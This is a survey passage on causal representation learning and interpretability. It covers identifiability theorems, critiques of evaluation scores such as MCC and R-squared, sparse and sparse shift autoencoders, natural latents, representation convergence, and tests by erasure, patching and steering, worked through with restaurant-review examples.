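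*Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filtering theorem of Rajendran and colleagues to physics. The theorem requires some filters to use one concept but not another, which is unnatural when the same quantities govern every experiment. Duffy and colleagues proved that this condition is unnecessary if the datasets differ enough in which values of each concept they select, and how tightly. They then tested the method on simulated systems.

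| System | Concepts | MCC on the unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator | Spring constant and damping | 0.71 |
| Ball hitting a rotating rod | Angular momentum and bounciness | 0.75 |
| Three models of magnets | Degree of magnetic order | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Schwinger model (quantum physics) | Average electric field | 0.88 to 0.92 |

Duffy and colleagues trained the network on Schwinger model systems with 6, 8 and 10 sites, and it did equally well on systems with 12 and 14. But this model and the magnets have only one concept each, so testing on them can't show whether the method separates concepts. A high correlation may not even identify the right concept. In a magnet, for instance, energy also changes as magnetic order disappears.

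Only the first two systems test separation, and their scores are lower. For the oscillator, the researchers also reconstructed the motion from the two learned coordinates. Adding noise to either coordinate increased the error from 0.0007 to about 0.019, which confirms their conclusion that the coordinates contain distinct information. But two different mixtures of the spring constant and the damping would too, so this test doesn't show that the coordinates separate them. The oscillator's score of 0.71 doesn't show this either, because an even mixture of two independent factors would get the same score.

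### How correlation raises the MCC

The MCC is the most popular score in this field. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used the MCC, nine used R-squared and two used a score called DCI. They then tested the scores on artificial encoders whose relation to the true factors they knew exactly.

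Take a coordinate that averages size and brightness, each with variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The sum of the two factors has variance 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each factor. Halving the sum doesn't affect correlations, so the coordinate's correlation with either factor is

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

This is 0.71 if size and brightness are independent and 0.97 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the coordinate is equally mixed in both cases.

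An encoder that output this average twice would still have an MCC of 0.97, even though it would give identical outputs for a large dim lamp and a small bright one with the same total.

Joshi and colleagues derive a similar formula for encoders that keep all the information. If one coordinate is size plus half of brightness and the other is brightness plus half of size, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. It approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* states that the MCC is 1 for such mixtures in general, which is true only at these extremes, but it is right to warn about using the MCC for causally related factors. Even the contrastive method's 0.89 on the noise-free tunnel is hard to interpret, because the five inputs were correlated.

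### Scores for random numbers

Suppose an encoder ignores the input and outputs m random numbers, and we compare these with the true factors on n samples. The true correlations are all zero, but each measured correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For each factor, the MCC looks for the best match among many coordinates, so it tends to choose a correlation that is large by chance. If there are many more coordinates than factors, the expected score is roughly

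√(2 ln m / n)

With 1,000 random coordinates and 100 samples, this is √(2 × 6.91/100) = 0.37. Anyone who compares thousands of activations in a language model with a few hundred labelled texts faces the same problem.

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC if m/n, the ratio of coordinates to samples, is above about 0.1. This threshold is a convenient warning sign, but it doesn't follow from the formula, in which the number of samples matters much more than the number of coordinates. At a ratio of 1, the formula gives 0.30 for 100 coordinates and 100 samples, but 0.12 for 1,000 of each. They also report much higher scores than the formula predicts. At a ratio of 0.5, random numbers scored 0.83, whereas the formula gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples. They attribute the gap to approximations that are poor for small samples. It is safer to measure the score of a random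 encoder with the same m and n.

The light tunnel experiment had enough samples to avoid this problem. For five coordinates and 6,000 test images, the formula gives only 0.02, so the contrastive method's score of 0.29 reflects a weak but real relationship with the factors.

### What R-squared can miss

R-squared avoids the problem with random numbers if we fit the regression on some samples and test it on others, since chance correlations don't carry over to new samples. Correlation between the factors also doesn't affect R-squared when the encoder mixes them linearly without losing information. For the two half-mixed coordinates above, R-squared is 1 whether or not size and brightness are correlated, because a regression can undo the mixing.

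For the same reason, R-squared doesn't measure whether the coordinates are separate. It suits a theorem that guarantees a block or a linear mixture, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But when factors are correlated, R-squared can be high even if the encoder loses information. For the encoder that outputs the average twice, R-squared is 0.95 for both factors when their correlation is 0.9.

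Researchers also use R-squared to check that a coordinate excludes the wrong factors, but this doesn't work for correlated factors either. In the original lamp catalogue, size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8, so a coordinate that equals size predicts brightness with an R-squared of 0.64. In the light tunnel, the multiview method's colour block predicted the second polariser's angle with an R-squared of about 0.64, but the inputs were correlated, so this doesn't prove that the block contained the angle.

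*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* reports a simulation in which one coordinate of a well-trained model recovered its target factor with an R-squared of 0.998, but also predicted two other factors at 0.75 and 0.80. When the researchers deliberately mixed those two factors into the coordinate, R-squared fell only to 0.94 for the target, and to 0.54 and 0.66 for the other two. Someone looking for a high score on the target and low scores on the others might have preferred the corrupted coordinate.

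The scores also differ in how they treat missing factors. If an encoder keeps only one of ten independent factors, the MCC is 1 when it averages only over matched pairs, while R-squared is correctly about 0.1. Extra coordinates cause other errors. If an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the pair determines the angle, but the MCC is below 1 because it uses only one of them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* describes R-squared as robust to extra coordinates in its overview, but in one of its experiments R-squared collapsed when the extra coordinates were nonlinear mixtures.

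DCI trains a model to predict the factors from the learned coordinates and measures whether each coordinate is important for only one factor. It is not reliable in every case. For linear mixtures, Joshi and colleagues found that the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though the coordinates were still mixtures of the factors. A perfect encoder can also score lower if one factor is the cube of another, because each coordinate then helps to predict both factors.

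### Two factors or four?

All these scores require a list of the true factors, but there may be more than one correct list. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with a resistor. We can measure the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly resistance depends on temperature. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20°C and rises by 0.4 ohms per degree. At 45°C, it is 110 ohms, so if the current is 0.2 amperes, the voltage must be 22 volts. We can therefore choose only two of the four quantities (temperature, resistance, current and voltage) freely.

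An encoder that outputs only temperature and current keeps all the information in the circuit's four factors, because temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage. An encoder with a separate coordinate for voltage is also valid, since voltage is a real property of the circuit. The scores can't reliably distinguish a redundant factor from a missing one. In the simulations, R-squared correctly counted a redundant factor as recovered when it depended on one other factor, as resistance does, but not when it depended jointly on two, as voltage does. It therefore gave too low a score to an encoder that had lost no information.

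The method of Duffy and colleagues can estimate the number of concepts by counting how many independent directions of change in the data affect the density ratios between environments. For the oscillator, it found two, regardless of how many coordinates they gave the encoder. For the circuit, we could at best learn from such a count that two quantities vary freely, but not whether to call them temperature and current or resistance and voltage.

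The right list depends on what we want to do with it. Temperature and current are enough to describe this resistor. But if an engineer might replace it, resistance can change while the temperature stays the same, so the list needs a third independent quantity. The list also affects which causal tests make sense. If it contains voltage, current and resistance, no experiment could isolate a direct effect of voltage on a feature, because we can't change the voltage while holding the other two fixed.

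### What a sound evaluation would report

Researchers should first state which grade of identifiability the method is claimed to achieve and which list of factors they use. They should also report how strongly those factors are correlated and how many factors, coordinates and samples there are. A score of 0.8 is much easier to interpret next to the scores of a random encoder of the same size and a network trained on the true factors. Every factor's score should be reported, since an average can hide a result like the multiview method's, which was good for colours and poor for angles. Running the method from several random starts and on a noise-free copy of the data helps to determine why it failed.

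If the method is supposed to separate the factors, the most direct test is to change one while holding the others fixed. In the light tunnel, one could rotate a single polariser and check that the coordinate for red stays the same, apart from noise.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes T-MEX, a score we can use when we know the factors' true values but can't set them. It tests whether each coordinate is still related to each factor after accounting for all the other factors, then counts the results that differ from the theorem's prediction. In the simulation with the corrupted coordinate, the well-trained model averaged 0.12 mismatches out of three, and the corrupted model had two. But Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX, too, has trouble with redundant factors and extra coordinates. It also counts a trace of a wrong factor as heavily as a large share if there are enough data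 to detect the trace.

The researchers also tried T-MEX on the ant videos, where the coordinate is a classifier's prediction of whether the ants are grooming. They trained 2,400 models. Among those with an accuracy above 80%, the models that passed the test gave significantly less biased estimates of the treatment effect than those that failed.

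## Do models trained to predict text recover the factors behind it?

Researchers could compare a representation with the true factors in the light tunnel, but they can't do this for ordinary text. Language models also do their main training without the interventions and matched pairs that many of the earlier theorems need. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Several theorems still describe what a representation must contain if these predictions are good enough.

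### What prediction alone fixes

A typical language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, h(x), at its last hidden layer. It also has a vector v(y) of the same length for every possible next word y, and it predicts

p(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x) · v(y))

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models make the same predictions for every text, an invertible linear transformation turns one representation into the other. The proof compares the probabilities of two words. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, which leaves

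log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = h(x) · (v(y₁) − v(y₀))

The left-hand side is the same for both models. M pairs of words give M linear equations for the M numbers in each representation, which we can solve if the difference vectors are linearly independent. This diversity condition is easy to meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

Suppose a model represents text from restaurant reviews with two coordinates. The first is the log odds of "delicious" against "fine" as the next word, and the second is the log odds of "friendly" against "fine". Another model could use the sum of the two as its first coordinate, keep the second, and subtract the second from the first to compute the log odds of "delicious". A text with coordinates (2, 1) in the first model has (3, 1) in the other, so the log odds of "delicious" are still 3 − 1 = 2. Both models make the same predictions,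 so the predictions don't determine what a single coordinate means.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they expected, the models' representations were more linearly related at the last layer, which the theorem covers, than at three earlier layers.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to models that have different numbers of dimensions or don't meet the diversity condition. In those cases, only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions have to be linearly related. They also showed that certain linear patterns hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. In many language models, for instance, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under the diversity condition, these vectors are parallel if and only if, after any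 text, the log odds between "easy" and "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log odds between "lucky" and "luckiest".

This result involves no assumptions about how people produce text and no reference to factors. Marconato and colleagues point out that the vectors for random strings of characters could also be parallel if the strings' probabilities had the same symmetry.

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions may not be enough to ensure similar representations. Suppose one model gives three words the probabilities 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005, and another swaps the last two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 0.001. But the log odds between the two unlikely words change from 1.1 to −1.1, and the representation depends on such log odds. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply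 Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the predictions of two models can be arbitrarily close by this measure even if no linear transformation relates their representations. It also reports pairs of image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In its simulations, wider networks had more similar representations.

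Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches factors in the process that generated the data. They prove that earlier layers can also be statistically identifiable, up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. Independent component analysis can remove much of the remaining rotation. Their proof of structural identifiability also requires a similar assumption about the process that generated the data, and a model that reconstructs the data perfectly.

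### From next words to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do make assumptions about the factors. In their model, every text comes with a combination c of concept values, such as good food and bad service. The concepts are discrete and may affect one another in any way. They generate both the text and the next word, and if we know the concepts, the text gives no further information about the next word:

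p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Unlike most theorems in causal representation learning, this one doesn't require the data to determine the factors completely. The researchers conclude that, approximately,

h(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the text. A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any combination c,

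log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

We average this over all combinations, weighting each by its probability given the word y alone. The first term then no longer depends on the text, so it becomes part of b. The second becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities in the list, and the third is an error term. We then compare M + 1 words and solve for h(x) as before.

Liu and colleagues need three conditions besides diversity to make the error small. The text and the next word together must almost determine the concepts. The probabilities of the concepts given only the next word must be almost the same for each of the M + 1 words. Replacing one of these words with another, while keeping the text the same, must change the log-probability of every combination of concepts by at most a small amount δ.

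By the equation above, the last condition means that the log odds between two of these words can differ by at most 2δ from one text to another. These log odds determine h(x), so as δ shrinks, the differences between texts that the theorem is supposed to explain shrink along with the error. The limit therefore doesn't establish that the error is small compared with those differences.

The linear relation can hold without this condition, though. Suppose reviewers use "friendly" only after good service and "rude" only after bad service, and they use "friendly" after good service as often as they use "rude" after bad service. The log odds between the two words then equal the log odds between good and bad service given the text. Since log odds between words are linear in h(x), the log odds between good and bad service are too.

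Even an exact version of the theorem wouldn't determine which concepts are the real ones. We can describe four kinds of restaurant by whether the food is good and whether the service is good, or by whether the food is good and whether the service matches it. Both descriptions pick out the same four kinds, so they have the same list of log-probabilities.

Liu and colleagues simulated data from random causal graphs and found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables, which made the concepts easier to infer. They also tested language models on 27 binary concepts, using pairs of words that differ in only one concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of the paired words and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the concept's two values. In several Llama and Pythia models, each classifier's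 weights aligned much more with the difference vector for its own concept than with those for other concepts.

This is consistent with the theorem, but it would also be likely under much weaker assumptions. A classifier that separates the two sides of a pair will tend to point along the difference between them. Unrelated directions are also nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

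### What the reviewer didn't mention

Suppose that 50% of the reviews in a corpus are of restaurants with good food, 50% are of restaurants with good service, and 90% are of restaurants with both or neither. A reviewer has praised the food and hasn't yet mentioned the service. If quality doesn't affect what reviewers choose to mention, the service was good with probability 0.9. An ideal model must therefore predict "friendly" as the next word with nine times the probability of "rude", and the log odds of good service in its representation are log 9, or about 2.2.

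Now suppose that the restaurant hires a worse cook and keeps its waiters. The next reviewer also doesn't mention the service, but complains about the food. The log odds for good service fall to −2.2, although the service hasn't changed. A feature that matches these log odds perfectly would be a natural candidate for the label "good service", but it responds directly to the food.

The strict factor-to-feature claim is therefore false for this feature, even though the model is ideal. More text from the same corpus wouldn't change this because 0.9 is the correct probability. The representation includes the correlation because it improves the predictions, just as the lamp probe used size to improve its estimate of brightness.

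Liu and colleagues interpret their theorem as evidence that language models capture the generative factors behind text. The example suggests a more limited reading, in which the representation contains what a well-informed reader of the corpus would believe about those factors. These beliefs match the factors when the text determines them, but otherwise they also depend on which factors usually occur together.

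### Unmixing the log-probabilities

Even if the log-posterior formula holds, the representation mixes the log-probabilities of all combinations of concept values, and 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Component Analysis* that under stricter conditions, the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of single concepts. There would be only 54 of these, two for each concept.

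The main additional requirement is that the text alone nearly determines every concept. Otherwise, the probabilities of single concepts can miss the dependence between them. If a reviewer mentions neither the food nor the service, each is good with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 probability that both are good, but the correct value is 0.45. The review that praises only the food doesn't meet the requirement either, because it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the service.

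Concept component analysis is designed to undo the mixture without labels. A linear encoder, followed by a normalisation step, estimates the log-probabilities, and a linear decoder reconstructs the representation from them. Many mixtures would fit equally well, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. The method therefore adds a sparsity penalty, on the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any text. The penalty applies to approximate probabilities instead of log-probabilities, because a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present.

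They then compared the method with sparse autoencoders on the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they estimated the concept's log-probability with a supervised linear classifier and found the learned feature that correlated best with this estimate. The best version of their method had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 across models, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for the sparse autoencoders. In another test, they trained classifiers on the features with only a few labelled examples. The new features often did better across 113 datasets, but the differences were not statistically significant. The new features also did better on nearly all of the eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

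The supervised classifier in the first test is a linear probe, so it may rely on something that accompanies the concept. A high correlation with the probe shows that an unsupervised method can find the same signal. If the probe's signal for "good service" partly reflects the food, the unsupervised feature will score high for reflecting the food too.

### Why sparse features need not be unique

A sparse autoencoder computes a long list of features a₁, a₂, … from the activations h, and most of them are 0 for any given text. It then reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with one direction for each feature:

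ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features. There are usually many more features than dimensions. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, but the objective favours the sparsest code, in which features may not match concepts this way.

Suppose good food adds one direction to the activations and good service adds another. An autoencoder with a feature for each concept reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the corpus above, both features are active for 45% of reviews, only one is active for 10% and neither is active for 45%, so the average is 1.0 active features per review. Another autoencoder has three features: "only the food is good", "only the service is good" and "both are good". It reconstructs the activations equally well, but at most one feature is active for each review, and the average is 0.55. A sparsity penalty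 that counts active features is therefore lower for the second autoencoder.

The three features are easy to interpret, and a person who read examples of each could describe them accurately. But the feature "only the food is good" switches off when the service improves, even though the food hasn't changed. The correlation in the corpus makes this outcome more likely because it makes the combined feature useful more often.

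Joshi and colleagues note in their position paper that automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even for random structure. As Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, the theorems that guarantee a unique sparse code require the directions to be nearly uncorrelated. Directions for related concepts, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, may not meet this condition. The usual encoder also can't always compute the best sparse code, even when the directions are correct.

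### Training on differences between texts

Sparse shift autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the difference between a model's activations on two texts. For example, two product descriptions might both describe a round frame but differ in its colour, its texture and whether the writer likes it. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the concepts that stay the same, so the autoencoder only has to represent the ones that changed. Nobody has to label the changes or know how many there are in a given pair.

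Let δ_z be the difference in activations and δ_c the difference in the concepts that vary between texts in at least some pairs. The theorem assumes that the activations are a linear function of all the concepts, so that

δ_z = A δ_c

The columns of A must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as varying concepts. The encoder and decoder are linear, apart from constant shifts, and the encoder has one output per varying concept. Training minimises reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero outputs below a limit β.

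If the differences within pairs cover all directions in the space of varying concepts, good reconstruction alone determines the concept differences up to an invertible linear mixture. To remove the mixture, the pairs in which any given concept stays the same must together include changes in every other varying concept, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. If all these conditions hold and β equals the true average number of changed concepts, the outputs are correct up to relabelling and rescaling.

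Suppose half of the review pairs differ only in food quality and half differ only in service quality. If each output represents one concept, only one output is nonzero for each pair. If the outputs were the sum and difference of the two concepts, both would be nonzero for every pair, which would exceed the limit β = 1. But if both concepts change in every pair, the correct outputs and the mixed ones both average two nonzero outputs per pair, so sparsity can't distinguish them.

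With at least three concepts, no pair has to change only one. It's enough to have some pairs that change food and service, some that change service and price, and some that change food and price, because each concept then stays the same in the pairs where the other two change. The concepts may also be correlated, but in an example from the position paper by Joshi and colleagues, the method can't recover sentiment and topic separately because they always change together.

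Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The table gives some of the MCC scores. The third column shows the best of four ordinary sparse autoencoders. The probe had access to the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
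| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The theorem would predict the large advantage on correlated concepts. On the more realistic texts in the last four rows, the advantage is smaller, and for refusal it is within the variation between runs. In these experiments, the encoder had one output per activation dimension, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. This departs from the theorem and may allow combined features again. When the researchers increased the number of outputs beyond the number of concepts, the MCC fell substantially, although steering became more accurate. They present the experiments as preliminary and don't claim that their method is always better.

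The assumption that activations are linear in the concepts is also doubtful when a text doesn't specify a concept. Suppose two reviews differ only in how they describe the food, and neither mentions the service. In the ideal model described above, the log odds for good service differ by 4.4 between them. If both reviews described the service as friendly, this difference would almost disappear. The same change in the food therefore produces different changes in the activations, and no single matrix A fits both pairs. In a corpus where most reviewers omit the service, the direction the method finds for food may include the model's estimate of the service.

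### When different learners find the same variable

If sparsity doesn't single out the right variables, perhaps agreement does. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different unobserved variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's variable. The answer depends on two conditions:

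- Mediation: given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines the variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can estimate it accurately by measuring any sizeable region, and once we know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

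The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any redundant variable. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to go through the mediator, and a redundant variable consists only of shared information. So if the first agent uses a natural latent and the second uses any mediator, the second agent's variable determines the first's. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ alone as its mediator, and each would then have to determine the first agent's variable.

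The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first.

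An exact natural latent exists only if some shared quantity can be determined from either observation alone and the two observations are independent given its value. Many concepts don't meet these conditions. For example, if X₁ is the food at a restaurant and X₂ is the service, knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. Food and service have no such shared quantity, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will use the same variable to explain the correlation between them.

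A natural latent also need not be a cause. If a dial on the wall always matches the dimmer setting of a lamp, the shared setting is a natural latent whether the dial controls the dimmer, the dimmer controls the dial or a computer controls both. If every restaurant's food were exactly as good as its service, the shared quality would also be a natural latent. Two agents would both find it, but one might call it "good food" and the other "good service".

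### Do models converge on reality?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar and converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

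How much models appear to converge depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity scores can rise merely because models get larger or because researchers report the best match among many layers. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, but remained for local measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

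*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove a global trend when researchers apply it to the maximum over layers, and so treats global convergence as an open question.

Shared architecture can also make models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a common global measure) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared knowledge. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. This conclusion may be too strong, because the models might also have learned some of the same real factors. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

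*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and warns that researchers might mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation. The restaurant reviews show how this could happen even if models converge perfectly. Two ideal models trained on the same corpus both give a probability of 0.9 for good service when a reviewer praises the food and doesn't mention the service. Under the diversity condition, their representations are linearly related, and retraining them will give the same result. The representations are therefore not an accident of one training run, but both models rely on the same correlation between food and service.

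Adding a model trained on another kind of data helps only if that data has different correlations. Cows probably appear with grass in both photographs and captions, so comparing models trained on each would be less informative than comparing two models trained on restaurant reviews, one from a city where good food and good service go together and one from a city where they are unrelated. Both models would give similar probabilities of good service for reviews that clearly describe the food and the service. For reviews that praise the food and don't mention the service, the first model would give a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5, and the difference would show how much of the first model's "good service" feature came from the food.

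## What shows that a concept inside a network causes its behaviour?

To test whether a network's feature for a concept such as sentiment affects its output, we have to edit the network's activations. We can erase the concept, copy activations from another input, or push them along a direction. The most demanding test swaps activations between inputs and compares the results with the predictions of a proposed causal model.

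### Erasing a concept

Suppose a language model has read a restaurant review and is about to complete the sentence "Overall, the visit was". At one layer, the activations include a number s, which is 1 after a positive review and −1 after a negative one. Later layers multiply s by 3 to get the log odds of "great" against "awful". Another number, c, is 3 after positive reviews and −3 after negative ones, but no later layer uses it. A probe can recover sentiment perfectly from either number.

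Erasure removes the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Erasing c changes nothing. Erasing s after a positive review lowers the log odds from 3 to 0, so if there are only two options, the probability of "great" falls from 95% to 50%. Erasure can therefore distinguish a number the model uses from one that only contains the same information.

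As with the mislabelled "brightness" feature, the test can't show that the name is right, because erasing a number that measured food quality might have almost the same effect. Erasure can also produce unnatural activations. No review in this example gives s = 0, so in a real network we couldn't be sure how later layers would respond to that value.

A model may normally use a component even if erasing it has no effect. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found backup attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2. These were largely inactive until researchers disabled the main heads. The backup heads then restored the model's performance.

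### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces activations with values from another input. We run the model on a positive review, save s, and insert it while the model processes a negative review. The log odds rise from −3 to 3, so this change in s is sufficient to change the answer.

A concept that can change a network's answer may not be necessary for that answer. Suppose a model writes "great" whenever at least one of two numbers, s and t, is positive, and both track sentiment. Inserting a positive s from a positive review into a negative one changes the answer to "great". But inserting a negative s into a positive review leaves the answer unchanged, because t is still positive. A researcher who ran only the first test might call s "the sentiment mechanism" and never discover t.

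Researchers run similar tests on circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a task. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the standard practice of running a circuit alone to test sufficiency, and running the rest of the network without it to test necessity. On two question-answering benchmarks, the rest of the network still had a faithfulness score of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means reproducing none of the model's behaviour. Randomly built circuits scored about the same, so this score is weak evidence of a second mechanism.

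### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the direction for s, this raises the log odds of "great" by 3α after any review. We don't need a second review, and we can check whether a stronger push has a larger effect. Steering that works on many new texts shows that the direction gives us control over sentiment.

The direction v might also control things other than sentiment. If it raises s but makes the text more scientific too, someone who measured only the output's sentiment would consider the steering a complete success.

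### Steering one concept and measuring four

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for such side effects. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with known values for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

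For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data anywhere from 0 to 1 by repeating some sentences more often than others.

They then trained several feature methods on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Three were sparse autoencoders: the common ReLU design; Top-K, which keeps only a fixed number of features active; and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The others were sparse shift autoencoders and linear probes.

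Probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC) until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders were usually at or near the top, and their MCC hardly changed as the correlation increased.

To see how the features divided up the concepts, the researchers used a version of DCI, which is based on how important each feature is for predicting each concept. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, and let qᵢⱼ be the share of concept j's importance that belongs to feature i. The disentanglement of a feature and the completeness of a concept are

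Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for D and the number of features for C, so both scores range from 0 to 1. A feature that matters only for sentiment has a disentanglement of 1, and one that matters equally for all four concepts scores 0. A feature with 90% of its importance for sentiment and 10% for tense scores 0.77. If ten features out of 1,000 are equally important for sentiment and the rest are irrelevant, sentiment has a completeness of 0.67.

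All the autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning that most features mattered for only one concept, but relatively low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over several features. Probes generally improved little beyond about ten features. Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change others.

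They tested this by choosing the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "positive", and setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer measured how the log odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity of a feature is

|change in its own concept value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Independence has the same numerator, but its denominator is the total change in that concept value when the researchers steer the features for other concepts. The table gives the average scores, with the highest score for any concept value in brackets.

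| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
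| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

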